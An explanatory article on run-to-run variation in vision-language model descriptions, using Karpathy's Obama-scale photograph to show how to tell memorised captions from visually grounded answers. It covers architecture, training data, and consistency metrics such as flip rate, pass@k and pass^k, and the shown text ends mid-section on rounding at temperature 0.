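# Why vision-language models describe the same picture differently from run to run, and how to tell a memorised caption from an understood image

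## How a vision-language model describes a picture, and why a good description can mislead

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes a picture and some text as input and answers in text. People use such models to caption photographs, read documents and answer questions about pictures. Their descriptions are hard to judge, partly because the same model can describe a picture well once and badly the next time it gets the identical request. A good description may also come from a caption that accompanied the picture in the training data, rather than from the picture itself.

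One photograph has become a standard illustration of the second difficulty. Taken by Pete Souza on 9 August 2010, it shows Barack Obama putting a toe on the scale while his trip director, Marvin Nicholson, weighs himself in a volleyball locker room at the University of Texas in Austin (reprinted in Eversberg, 2024, *Revisiting Karpathy’s “State of Computer Vision and AI”*). The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy opened his blog post of 22 October 2012, *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, with the photograph and listed what a viewer must know to find it funny. There are three mirrors, so some of the people are reflections. The scale is a few white pixels that blend into the background, and a viewer identifies it mostly from the man's pose. A foot on a scale adds force, so the reading will be too high. The man cannot see the foot, people are self-conscious about their weight, and the onlookers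 are laughing at a confusion that has not happened yet. Karpathy (2012) concluded that the field was "very, very far" from a machine that could do all this.

Karpathy's post poses a challenge and gives the answer directly beneath the photograph, so anyone who gathers web pages to train a model may collect both together. Copies have multiplied since. An aggregator site carries the full text, and *Flamingo*, a set of Yale lecture slides by Azerbayev (2023), reproduces the start of the list as a challenge for computer vision.

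In May 2022, the DeepMind researcher Roman Ring posted a demonstration of Flamingo, the early DeepMind vision-language model those slides describe, responding to the photograph. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind gives a taste of Google's possible answer to ChatGPT*, Karpathy found it "not exactly convincing, but cute". Some answers were wrong or inexact, the questions steered the model heavily, and it was unclear whether Flamingo understood the joke. OpenAI's later GPT-4 reportedly did better, though the evidence is second-hand. One poster on Physics Forums remembered Karpathy reporting that GPT-4 could explain the picture. In the same thread, *Can AI Truly Understand This Simple Image?*, the user "jack action" passed on a comment that Karpathy saw a risk that the image, or something derived from it, was in the training data.

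Suppose GPT-4 did explain the joke correctly. An explanation worked out from the picture would mention the foot, the scale and the unsuspecting man, and so would an explanation recalled from Karpathy's post. The weight of a correct answer $E$ as evidence between the two is the ratio

$$\frac{P(E \mid \text{worked out from the picture})}{P(E \mid \text{recalled from the web})}$$

If both probabilities are close to 1, their ratio is also close to 1 and the odds barely change. The answer is still evidence against a third possibility, that the model had neither the skill nor the memory.

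Specific details can change how likely it is that a description was memorised. Nothing in a picture of men in suits shows the date, so a model that includes "9 August 2010" got it from text. The word "hallway" is harder to interpret. Karpathy's post places the men in a hallway and the caption places them in a locker room, so a model that answers "hallway" may be repeating the post or making the same guess Karpathy made from the picture.

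### From pixels to words

Most current models combine an image encoder, a small connecting network and a language model. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes this arrangement in a family of models from Alibaba's Qwen team.

Software first fits the picture to a size the encoder accepts. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the arithmetic for Gemma 3, an open model from Google. The encoder divides an input of 896 × 896 pixels into a 64 × 64 grid of patches, each 14 × 14 pixels, and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each of the 4,096 patches. Averaging over neighbouring patches then shrinks the grid to 16 × 16, which leaves 256 vectors, called image tokens, each standing for a square of 56 × 56 pixels. The encoder mixes information between patches, so each token also carries some information about its surroundings, but the toe of a shoe on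 the edge of a scale might still occupy only one or two of the 256 tokens. If the encoder or the averaging loses that detail, anything the language model writes about it is a guess.

Other designs avoid the fixed square. *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) contrasts fixed-size encoders, for which developers often split large pictures and reassemble the pieces, with encoders that process a picture at its original resolution. Qwen3-VL takes the second approach and merges each 2 × 2 block of encoder outputs into one token, so a larger picture yields more tokens. As a result, a resized copy of a photograph can reach the language model as a different set of numbers even if it looks identical to a person.

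The connecting network converts the image tokens to the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then receives both kinds of input in the same sequence. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in Qwen2.5-VL, the image vectors go into the language model's context "like the embedding of any other token", where a token is a word or part of a word.

The language model then writes the answer one token at a time. For a single picture $x$ and an answer made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$, the formula that Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), in *Flamingo*, use reduces to

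$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} p(y_\ell \mid y_{<\ell},\, x)$$

At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the picture and the text so far. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats. It can either always pick the most probable token or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws a less probable token.

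Suppose a model gives each token in a 50-token description a probability of 0.9. If the model samples its tokens, the chance of getting exactly that description is $0.9^{50}$, about 0.5%. So different wording from run to run is normal even when the model gives every token a high probability. Different content is more serious, and it can begin with one word. Once the answer contains "the man on the scale is posing", every later word has to fit a man who is posing.

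Each probability depends on the picture $x$ and on the preceding text, but the formula doesn't set how much influence each has, and sometimes the text dominates. Alayrac and colleagues show Flamingo giving answers that are likely given the question alone but wrong for the picture. They suspect that tendencies inherited from the language model are partly responsible.

### Where a picture or its caption can enter

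The language model usually trains on text first, learning to predict the next word in a vast collection of documents before anyone connects it to an encoder. Those documents can include a caption without its picture, or Karpathy's whole list. If the finished model later receives the photograph and the encoder detects Obama, a scale and laughing men, those few cues might be enough for the model to reproduce the text. It would then be repeating an explanation of a picture that was never in its training data.

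The encoder has its own training. CLIP, a common method, pulls the vector for a picture towards the vector for its caption and away from the vectors for other captions. In *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling*, Bordes, Pang and colleagues (2024) put the original CLIP training set at 400 million pairs from the web. The encoder in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) was trained on more than 6 billion pairs, including machine-written captions and alt text, the short descriptions that web authors attach to images. Pictures and captions enter this kind of training together, but the encoder learns to match them and never has to write a caption. Bordes and colleagues also describe encoders that learn by filling in hidden parts of images, which can be trained on pictures without any text.

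Developers often reuse encoders. According to *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025), MiMo-VL combines an encoder from Qwen2.5 with a language model from Xiaomi. A complete search for the Obama photograph in MiMo-VL's training data would therefore have to include the data another company used to train the encoder.

Next, developers join the parts and train them on pictures with text. Qwen3-VL's first stage adjusts only the connecting network, on about 67 billion tokens of captions, visual knowledge and text recognition. The next stage adjusts all the parts on roughly a trillion tokens, which include web documents with text and images in their original order, such as a blog post with a photograph at the top. Flamingo's developers collected about 43 million web pages of this kind over several months in 2021, but used only a random stretch of 256 tokens from each. Karpathy's post is several times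 longer than that. If it had been among them, a stretch from the middle of the list could have supplied the explanation without the photograph.

This joint training is the stage at which a model could most directly learn to recite a caption. The developers of AndesVL, a model for mobile phones, compute the training error on text tokens only, as *AndesVL Technical Report* (2025) notes. The model gets no credit for reproducing the picture, only for predicting the words that go with it. For one picture the error is

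$$-\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \log p(y_\ell \mid y_{<\ell},\, x)$$

and there are two ways to reduce it. The model can get better at reading pictures in general, or it can store this caption for this picture. The error falls either way, so a low value does not reveal which of the two happened.

Developers may also change a caption before training. Qwen's team rewrote web captions with a model that received both the original text and the image, so a name or an explanation from the original can survive in new words. Flamingo's team removed dates and locations that it considered irrelevant from the captions in one of its collections. A model trained on the Obama photograph under that rule might well have learned the joke but not the date. A missing date is therefore little evidence against a memorised caption, although a date in an answer suggests that the model learned it from text.

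The last stage is instruction tuning, in which the model learns to answer requests from worked examples. This stage can be small. *Native Visual Understanding* (2025) describes a recipe that uses 558,000 image-text pairs to train the connecting network, then either 665,000 or 779,000 instruction examples. A picture can enter training here with a question and answer instead of its old caption. Some developers add further steps. OpenAI pretrained GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, on internet and licensed data, then tuned it on human preferences. OpenAI's *GPTV System Card* describes the pretraining data only in general terms. Qwen's team trained partly on the output of stronger models, which could pass on explanations they had memorised.

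### Consistent, correct, memorised, grounded

People who say that a model "really saw" a picture may have any of four properties in mind. An answer is consistent if repeated runs agree with it, and correct if it is true of the picture. It is memorised if it draws on stored details of a particular training example that the model could not have inferred from other examples. It is visually grounded if it depends on the picture and changes correctly when the relevant part of the picture changes. For any two of these properties, an answer can have one without the other, as the following invented cases show.

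| Pair | A case where they separate |
|---|---|
| Consistent and correct | Every run reports two mirrors in the Obama photograph. Karpathy counted three. |
| Consistent and memorised | The stored caption comes out in one run, and a vague sentence about men in suits in the next. |
| Consistent and grounded | One run describes the mirrors and another the scale. The answers differ, yet each follows the picture. |
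| Correct and memorised | The model recites a web caption that named the wrong man. |
| Correct and grounded | Asked how many legs the dog in a picture has, the model answers "four". It would give the same answer for a dog with three. |
| Memorised and grounded | Someone edits Obama out of the photograph, and the model still tells the story of his toe. |

Inconsistent descriptions are easy to find in practice. The GDELT Project's *The Limitations Of Multimodal Large Language Models* describes sending the same image to an older model several times. One reply described an orange and white cat on a windowsill "about 12 inches wide", though there was no cat. The next described a person in a black hoodie holding a sign in front of a building. A user who sent the image only once would not have known that the description could change so completely.

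Memorisation is harder to detect from answers alone. The GDELT Project's *Multimodal Generative AI Experiments* compared two older models and concluded that GPT-4 described only what was in the image, while Gemini Pro Vision used images as "seeds" for recounting its training data. That conclusion may well be right, but a fluent paragraph about a news photograph looks much the same whether the model recalled it or composed it, so a reader can suspect memorisation but cannot confirm it.

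A description can also be both memorised and grounded in the image. A model might have memorised Karpathy's explanation and still stop giving it when the image no longer shows the foot on the scale. Evidence that the photograph was in the training data therefore would not show that the model ignores the pixels.

### What "understanding" means here

From here on, we say a model understands a picture, with respect to some question, to the extent that its answers change when relevant details change and stay the same when irrelevant ones do. If we remove Obama's foot from the scale with an image editor, leave everything else alone and ask again why the men are laughing, the answer should no longer mention the foot. If we instead crop a strip of wall from the edge, the explanation should stay the same. A model can pass this test for the foot and fail it for the mirrors, so each result applies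 to a particular question about a picture, not to the model as a whole.

This definition allows a model to use prior knowledge, meaning what it has learned about a kind of thing in general. Karpathy called the pixel values "just a tip of a huge iceberg", and most of the list concerns how scales work and how people feel about their weight. No photograph contains those facts, so the model has to get them from elsewhere. A person who gets the joke uses the same knowledge, and nobody counts that as cheating. A description is suspect when the model has stored what someone once wrote about this one photograph and repeats it whatever the pixels show.

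This behavioural test compares the model's inputs with its outputs. It does not address whether the model has anything like the experience of getting a joke, a question that philosophers dispute and that editing a photograph cannot settle.

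## Measuring how much the answers vary from run to run

Two different answers to the same request show that a model's answers vary, but not how often it correctly explains the joke in the Obama photograph, or whether its answers vary as much for other pictures. To measure both, an investigator has to repeat the request many times for each of many pictures and keep everything else fixed.

### Repeating the request

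Every run should send the same image file, since even a recompressed copy can produce different image tokens. Each run also has to use the same question, instructions, example pictures (if any), temperature, limit on answer length and limit on how much the model may reason first. The investigator should request an exact model version, since a provider can put a new model behind a general name. Each run needs a new conversation, because otherwise the model can read its previous answer and repeat it.

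Even settings that look minor may change some answers. In *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models whether each of 198 face portraits was a real photograph or made by AI. When they raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to its maximum, 6.6% of its answers changed, although its accuracy rose only from 92.8% to 94.3%. They had no repeat run at the original setting for this model, so some of those answers might have changed anyway. Another model, Kimi K3, gave 21 unusable answers because it reached the length limit. The investigator should decide before the first run whether to count such an answer as wrong, as a change or as missing.

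Runs should also be close together in time. An investigator comparing two prompts can alternate between them, so that any change on the provider's side affects both equally.

After the runs, someone scores every answer and records how many runs were right for each picture. The report also includes the average over all pictures, but this can't replace the counts for single pictures. If a model explains the Obama photograph in five runs out of ten, the average over a thousand other photographs is very little help in finding out why.

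### Agreement, flips, pass@k and pass^k

The agreement rate is the share of pairs of runs that give the same answer. If a picture has $n$ runs and answer $c$ came up $n_c$ times, its agreement rate is

$$A = \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

If a model counts the mirrors in the photograph ten times and answers "three" seven times and "two" three times, then $A = (7 \times 6 + 3 \times 2)/(10 \times 9)$, or 53%. The agreement rate for a whole test is the average over its items, and it doesn't depend on which answers are right.

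The flip rate is the share of items whose answer changes at least once. Adding runs can raise it but never lower it, so flip rates measured over two runs and over six aren't comparable. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 95% of the time, the chance of seeing both answers in $k$ runs is $1 - 0.95^k - 0.05^k$. That is 9.5% for two runs and 26% for six, though the model is equally stable in both cases.

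People also use flip rates for harmless changes of input, such as a reworded question. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) gives an example from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems without pictures. The median model solved at least one rewording of 64% of the problems it had failed in their original wording, and failed at least one rewording of 18% of those it had solved. To learn how much of this is due to wording, one would also have to rerun the original wording and count the answers that change anyway.

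The last two measures count right answers. Let $p_i$ be the chance that a model gets item $i$ right in a single run, and assume that the runs are independent. Over $N$ items,

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right], \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^{\,k}$$

Pass@k is the share of items the model gets right in at least one of $k$ runs, and pass^k is the share it gets right in all of them. When $k = 1$, both equal the model's average accuracy. Pass@k is useful to someone who can recognise a right answer and discard the others, while pass^k is more useful to someone who has to rely on whichever answer the model gives.

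Two hypothetical models, both with an average accuracy of 70%, show how far these measures can differ. The first has a 70% chance of getting each item right on any run. Its pass@3 is $1 - 0.3^3$, or 97.3%, and its pass^3 is $0.7^3$, or 34.3%. The second always gets half the items right and has a 40% chance on each of the others. Its pass^3 is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.4^3$, or 53.2%.

| | Every item right 70% of the time | Half always right, half right 40% of the time |
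|---|---|---|
| Average score | 70% | 70% |
| pass@3 | 97.3% | 89.2% |
| pass^3 | 34.3% | 53.2% |
| Flip rate over three runs | 63% | 36% |
| Agreement between two runs | 58% | 76% |

The last two rows treat an answer as either right or wrong. The second model would be much easier to investigate because all its instability is in half of the items, and someone could look at what those items have in common. For any given average, pass^k is lowest when every item has the same chance of success, so a pass^k well above that minimum is a sign that the model reliably answers some items correctly.

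When a picture has more than $k$ runs, the unbiased estimate of its pass^k is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs in which every answer was right. For a picture with seven right answers in ten runs, the estimate of pass^3 is $\binom{7}{3}/\binom{10}{3} = 35/120$, or 29%. Cubing the observed success rate instead gives $0.7^3$, or 34%, and this method overestimates pass^3 on average.

### How many runs, and how many pictures

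The number of runs needed depends on how rare a failure the investigator wants to catch. If a model fails on a picture 10% of the time, three runs will include at least one failure only 27% of the time, and five runs 41%. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. After $n$ runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as roughly $3/n$, which is 10% for 30 runs.

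Running every picture thirty times can be expensive, so a sensible plan is to run a large set of pictures about five times each and then run the interesting ones thirty more times. The second batch has to be scored separately, because a picture chosen for doing badly in the first five runs probably had some bad luck and will tend to do better in the next thirty, even if the model has not changed.

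Repeating a test reduces the uncertainty about how a model does on the pictures in that test, but not about how it would do on others, so more runs cannot make up for too few pictures. In *VIALS*, Lau, Udumulla and colleagues (2026) ran each model three times on 161 questions about laboratory images, such as microscope pictures and gel blots. Their error bars show how much the average would move if someone gave the model the same questions again. The average could move further with a different set of questions.

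Related pictures also give less information than the same number of independent ones. Kim and colleagues' test includes three versions of each face, one real and two made by AI. They checked their estimate of a score's uncertainty by resampling whole faces, keeping all three versions together, because a model that misjudges one version may be more likely to misjudge the others.

### Scoring free descriptions

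Yes-or-no answers are easy to compare. Descriptions are harder, because two descriptions can share hardly any words and both be right.

The most informative method is to check each run's description against a list of facts. For the Obama photograph, the list might include the foot on the scale, the man's unawareness of it and the number of mirrors. A person marks each fact as right, wrong or not mentioned. "Wrong" and "not mentioned" need separate marks because a model that mentions the foot in half its runs and never contradicts it is behaving quite differently from one that says half the time that nobody is touching the scale. The weakness is that somebody has to write the list in advance, so it won't cover invented details such as a cat. The scorer therefore also needs to record every false claim that isn't on the list.

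A cheaper method compares meanings automatically. Software turns each description into a vector and measures the angle between the two vectors:

$$\text{similarity}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A value near 1 means that the descriptions closely resemble each other. This method is adequate for finding a run whose description is completely off the subject, but it is poor at detecting small differences that matter. "His foot is on the scale" and "his foot is next to the scale" will probably get a high similarity, even though the joke depends on the difference. Two accurate descriptions, one of the mirrors and one of the scale, may get a low similarity. The method also measures only consistency, so a model that repeats the same mistake in every run gets a perfect score.

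A third option is to have a second model judge each answer. Lau and colleagues gave a judge model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, the question, the answer and a short reference answer from an expert. On 4,685 answers the judge agreed with human graders 99.9% of the time. This is strong evidence for using a judge with short answers, where it mostly has to recognise that two numbers or labels mean the same thing. The result doesn't extend to a paragraph with a dozen claims and no reference answer. If the judge has to look at the picture itself, its own visual mistakes also affect the score. A judge can also vary from run to run, and giving it the same description several times will show how much of the apparent variation comes from the judging.

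A fixed rule can score the answers to some questions. In *CrossProjection* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026), models had to find the same object in two architectural drawings, such as a plan and an elevation, and draw a box around it in the second. A box passes if the ratio of its overlap with the correct box to the total area the two cover is at least 0.60. For questions about where a section cuts through a building, two experts independently marked the range of acceptable positions, and their ranges gave the same verdict on 99.5% of 1,080 answers. There is very little scoring noise here, but with a pass mark, a box that moves by a few pixels can go from 0.61 to 0.59 and count as a flip. Recording the ratio as well as the verdict can distinguish this from a case where the model chose a different object.

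Turning the task into multiple choice to avoid these difficulties can change the result drastically. Li, Lin and colleagues compared the two formats on the same 134 targets. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the right candidate from a list for 120 of them but drew an acceptable box for only 16. How stable the model is at choosing from a list would therefore be a poor guide to how stable it is at finding something unaided.

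### How much recent models vary

Li, Ruan and colleagues (2026) ran one of the cleaner tests of identical requests in *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video*, though with videos rather than still pictures. They used 43 home videos of small children at play, 12 of whom specialists had rated as autistic and 31 as developing typically. The researchers sent Gemini 2.5 Pro the same request five times for each video at temperature 0, the setting at which the software should always pick the most probable token.

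The model's accuracy in the five runs was 72.1%, 69.8%, 76.7%, 69.8% and 76.7%, or between 30 and 33 of the 43 videos. Results for the 12 autistic children varied proportionally more, with the model identifying seven of them in some runs and nine in others. Part of the error came from the service, which returned an empty answer for the same video in three of the runs.

The standard deviation of these five scores is 3.5 points. If the model had the same 73% chance of answering correctly on every video, the expected standard deviation would be about 6.8 points. Five runs give only a rough estimate, but the smaller observed value suggests that the model was consistent on many videos and erratic on a few.

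The same researchers then tested Gemini 3.1 Pro with eight combinations of prompts and decision rules, three runs each. Between 16.3% and 37.2% of the videos changed their label at least once, with a median of 19.8%. These runs used different random seeds (the starting numbers for any random choices), so strictly speaking the requests weren't identical. The published flip rates and pass^3 scores are enough to sort the videos into three groups for three of the arrangements:

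| Who gives the verdict | Average accuracy | Right in all three runs | Changed | Wrong in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model, in a single step | 69.0% | 26 | 7 | 10 |
| A second model, from the first one's written observations | 77.5% | 29 | 9 | 5 |
| A fixed formula, from more tightly controlled observations | 86.0% | 32 | 8 | 3 |

The single-step arrangement has the lowest flip rate of the three but also the lowest accuracy, so flip rate alone is a poor basis for choosing an arrangement. Some of its stability comes from ten videos that it got wrong every time, nine of which showed typical children that it labelled autistic.

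For still pictures, the best figures come from Kim and colleagues' test with face portraits, also at temperature 0. Before each question, the model saw four labelled portraits as examples. The researchers ran the test six times per model with different examples each time, and 25.7% of the answers changed at least once. Because the new examples could have caused some of these changes, the researchers also sent four of the models their original requests a second time. Each figure in the table below compares two passes.

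| Model | Answers that changed with the same examples | Answers that changed with different examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.1% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.6% | 14.4% |

The examples caused most of the change for Claude and Qwen, but most of the change for the two OpenAI models would have happened without them. GPT-5.5's figures differ by only 2.3 points, and with 198 portraits the sampling error on the 9.1% alone is about 2 points, so the examples may have had almost no effect on that model. The repeat took place 15 days after the original test, so the first column also includes the effect of any changes the providers made in between.

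The table is good evidence that large run-to-run variation isn't inevitable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer on three of 198 portraits. On a simple choice between two labels, some models are nearly deterministic while others on the same test change one answer in ten, so a single figure for how much vision-language models vary would be meaningless.

A model's score can also stay steady while its individual answers change. If a model gets 50 out of 100 questions right in each of two runs, ten answers may have gone from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right. For Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-Flash, overall scores had a standard deviation of only 0.9 points across the passes with different examples, but 29% and 32% of their answers, respectively, changed at least once.

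Models' explanations of their answers do little to show which run is right. Kim and colleagues found that when models mentioned unnaturally smooth skin, they were 24.4 points more accurate than usual on AI portraits and 77.6 points less accurate on real ones. A model that has answered "AI" tends to describe the skin as too smooth, whether or not it is. If the next run gives the opposite answer, it will probably come with a plausible explanation too.

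### Being right every time

On harder questions, a model's average accuracy can be much higher than the share of questions it gets right in every run. In Lau and colleagues' test with laboratory images, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash tied for the highest average accuracy, 26.5%, but they got fewer than 17% of the questions right in all three runs.

If every question had the same chance of success, pass^3 would be only $0.265^3$, about 2%. So if the true figure is anywhere near 17%, these models consistently answer some questions correctly and get many others right rarely or never.

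The same two numbers also set a minimum for pass@3. Questions that a model got right every time account for at most 17 points of its average, which leaves at least 9.5 points. A question with two right answers out of three counts two thirds as much as one with three, so at least 14% of the questions must have been right in one or two runs. Each model therefore got at least 31% of the questions right in one or more runs. A user who saw one good answer to one of these questions could easily overestimate the model's chance of getting it right again.

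The newest evidence concerns much easier questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam. The questions come in families of four close variants, and 79 of the 136 families include images, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026).

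The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On a stricter measure, which requires a model to be right on all four variants across repeated attempts, they averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100% when one success was enough, so they could evidently solve these tasks, but not consistently. Because the stricter measure combines changes in the question with repeated attempts, it doesn't show how much of the drop would remain if the models got exactly the same question each time.

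Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. This is a reasonable way to build a test of weak points, but the results apply more to questions known to cause trouble than to everyday photographs.

Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. According to Rojas, these included misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). Images appear in 58% of the questions, which would produce some imbalance, but the models were also wrong about twice as often on questions with an image as on questions without one. Kelly and colleagues also found that additional reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols.

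### Why some items flip and others don't

An answer is most likely to change when two options are nearly tied. Suppose a model is counting the mirrors in a picture and gives "three" a probability of 0.51 and "two" 0.49. If the software samples its words, each answer will appear in about half the runs. Even at temperature 0, a tiny difference in the calculation can make "two" the more probable word. If the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.01, the same difference won't change the answer.

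In the autism study's most accurate setup, a model describes the child's behaviour in a video, and a formula then uses those notes to label the child. The formula gives each kind of behaviour a weight, adds the weights and labels the child as possibly autistic if the total reaches 1.5. It always gives the same result for the same notes, so if the label changes between runs, the notes must have changed.

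Ten of the 31 typical children had a total of zero in every run, and five of the 12 autistic children were above 1.8 in every run, so their labels never changed. Eight videos crossed the 1.5 cut-off between runs, and two typical children landed exactly on it in one run each. For half of the autistic children the total varied by 1.4 or more, which is nearly the distance from zero to the cut-off. A label can therefore stay the same while the description behind it varies a good deal, as long as the total stays on one side of the cut-off. Li, Ruan and colleagues mention earlier work that found high consistency when models rated behaviours in selected public videos on a graded scale, and point out that this measures something different from the consistency of a yes-or-no label near a cut-off.

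The number of details a question requires also affects how much the answers vary. In another item from *Humanity's First Exam*, the model must give the colour of the third letter in each of five words on a neon sign, and one wrong colour makes the whole answer wrong. A model that reads each colour correctly 97% of the time, and makes its mistakes independently, would get all five right only 86% of the time. A long description contains many more claims, so its wording and details can change in almost every run while the model's answer to a simple question about the same picture stays the same.

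Items can also be stable because the model misses the same thing each time. In the autism study, the formula labelled three autistic children as typical in all three runs. The model had written down almost nothing about them, so the formula had little to add up. More runs would not have flagged these labels as unstable, and only the specialists' ratings showed that they were wrong.

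## Finding out why the answers vary

Suppose a model explains the joke in the Obama photograph in five runs out of ten. The ten requests may not have been identical. The software may have picked different words at random, or rounding errors may have decided between two words that were almost equally probable. The model may also be so sensitive that trivial differences in the picture or the question change its answer. It makes sense to check the input first, because an unnoticed change there makes every other test hard to interpret.

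### Did the model receive the same input?

Before each run, an investigator can compute a checksum of the picture file, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. Files that look identical can differ in ways that matter to a model. In *A Picture is Worth 170 Tokens*, Looney found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, ignored transparency and used the colour stored in transparent pixels, which image viewers don't show. It could read black text on "transparent white" but not on "transparent black", though both backgrounds look the same to a person. JPEG photographs can't have this problem because the format has no transparency, but logos and screenshots can.

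The same file can also reach two models at very different sizes. According to OpenAI's *Images and vision* guide, many of the company's models divide pictures into patches of 32 × 32 pixels, and the service shrinks any picture that exceeds the model's limit, which is controlled by a setting called "detail". If the user leaves this setting out, GPT-5.4 gets at most 2,500 patches and GPT-5.5 at most 10,000. For GPT-4o, the service follows an older rule: it shrinks a large picture until its shorter side is 768 pixels, then cuts it into tiles. The table applies these rules to a photograph of 4,000 × 3,000 pixels in which a small feature, such as the toe of a shoe, is 100 pixels wide.

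| Model and setting | Size after shrinking | Width of the detail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, "high" | 1,024 × 768 | 26 pixels |
| GPT-5.4, setting left out | 1,824 × 1,368 | 46 pixels |
| GPT-5.5, setting left out | 3,669 × 2,752 | 92 pixels |

If someone switches from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and gets a better description, part of the improvement may therefore come from a larger picture. Setting "detail" to "high" gives both models the same size limit.

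Other providers have their own rules. Anthropic counts patches of 28 × 28 pixels and limits the longer side to 1,568 pixels on its standard models and 2,576 on its high-resolution ones. The simplest precaution is to shrink the picture below every limit beforehand and send that same file each time, so that the service should not need to resize it. The investigator should also record the input token count the service reports for each run. If the count changes between supposedly identical requests, something in the input has changed.

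Very large pictures may not reach the model. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of a 6,000 × 6,000 picture, which takes 35,344 patches on GPT-5.6 at the "original" setting. OpenAI rejects anything above 30,000 patches instead of shrinking it further. If an app hides the error message and sends only the question, the model may describe a picture it never received.

Everything else in the request, including other pictures, is also part of the input. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the main object in photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, by choosing from 1,000 names. When they put ten photographs in each request instead of one, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy fell from 42.6% to 27.2%, while GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL stayed within a percentage point of their earlier scores.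 But when all the pictures in a request came from the same class, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 86.0%, because the models tended to give every picture in a request the same label. This is another reason to start each run in a new conversation.

Users of chat apps have less control. The app usually puts its own instructions before the user's question, and it may add the date or notes from earlier conversations. The provider can change any of these, or the model itself, without changing anything the user sees. A developer interface removes most of this uncertainty because it lets the investigator set the whole request and choose a dated model version. Sending the same few control pictures with every set of runs also helps. If the answers to all the controls shift on the same day, the provider has probably changed something.

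### Random choice of words

If the inputs match, the next suspect is sampling. The probabilities come from scores, one for each token, which the software converts with a formula called the softmax. For a token with score $z_i$ at temperature $T$,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose only two words are possible, "three" with a score of 2.0 and "two" with a score of 1.0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27%. At temperature 0.5, dividing by $T$ doubles the gap between the scores, and the probabilities become 88% and 12%. At 0.1, the software would pick "two" about once in 22,000 draws. The formula is undefined at $T = 0$, so at that setting software picks the word with the highest score.

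Lowering the temperature does not change which word has the highest score. If "two" scores highest but the picture shows three mirrors, a lower temperature makes the mistake more frequent.

The effect on whole answers is large because a long answer contains many draws. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent text prompts to two small models 20 or 30 times each and divided the number of different answers by the number of runs. At temperature 0.7 the result was 0.99 for both models, so nearly every run produced a new answer. At temperature 0 it was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B. This measure counts any change of wording as a new answer, so it doesn't show how often the content changed.

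Content can diverge too, because later words have to fit the earlier ones. Suppose a model has written "The man on the scale is" and gives "weighing" a probability of 0.7 and "posing" 0.3. After "weighing", it mentions Obama's foot 60% of the time. After "posing", it mentions the foot only 5% of the time, because a man posing for a photograph has no reading to tamper with. Overall, the foot appears in $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.05$, or about 44%, of the descriptions. A user would get a good description of the same picture in some runs and a poor one in others, and much of the difference would begin with one word.

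An investigator can test for this by finding the first word where the good and poor descriptions differ. If the software allows it, they can then supply the answer up to and including "weighing", let the model continue, and do the same with "posing". If the model mentions the foot equally often after both words, the early word was not the cause.

Reasoning gives answers many more chances to diverge. Many current models write intermediate steps before the answer, sometimes thousands of tokens, and the software samples those too. If one reasoning trace contains "two mirrors, one on each side" and another "three mirrors", the final answers will probably differ, even if the model assigns a very high probability to each word in its last sentence. High probabilities in the final answer are therefore poor evidence of stability when a long trace precedes it. Different traces can also lead to the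 same conclusion, so the investigator should compare the conclusions as well as the traces.

The direct test for sampling is to run the request thirty times at the usual temperature and thirty times at 0. If the variation disappears at 0, sampling caused it. If it shrinks but doesn't disappear, there is another cause as well. Some services don't let users set the temperature, which makes sampling hard to separate from the effects of rounding.

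### Rounding at temperature 0

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A model's scores come from sums with thousands of terms, and adding the terms in a different order can change the scores' last digits.

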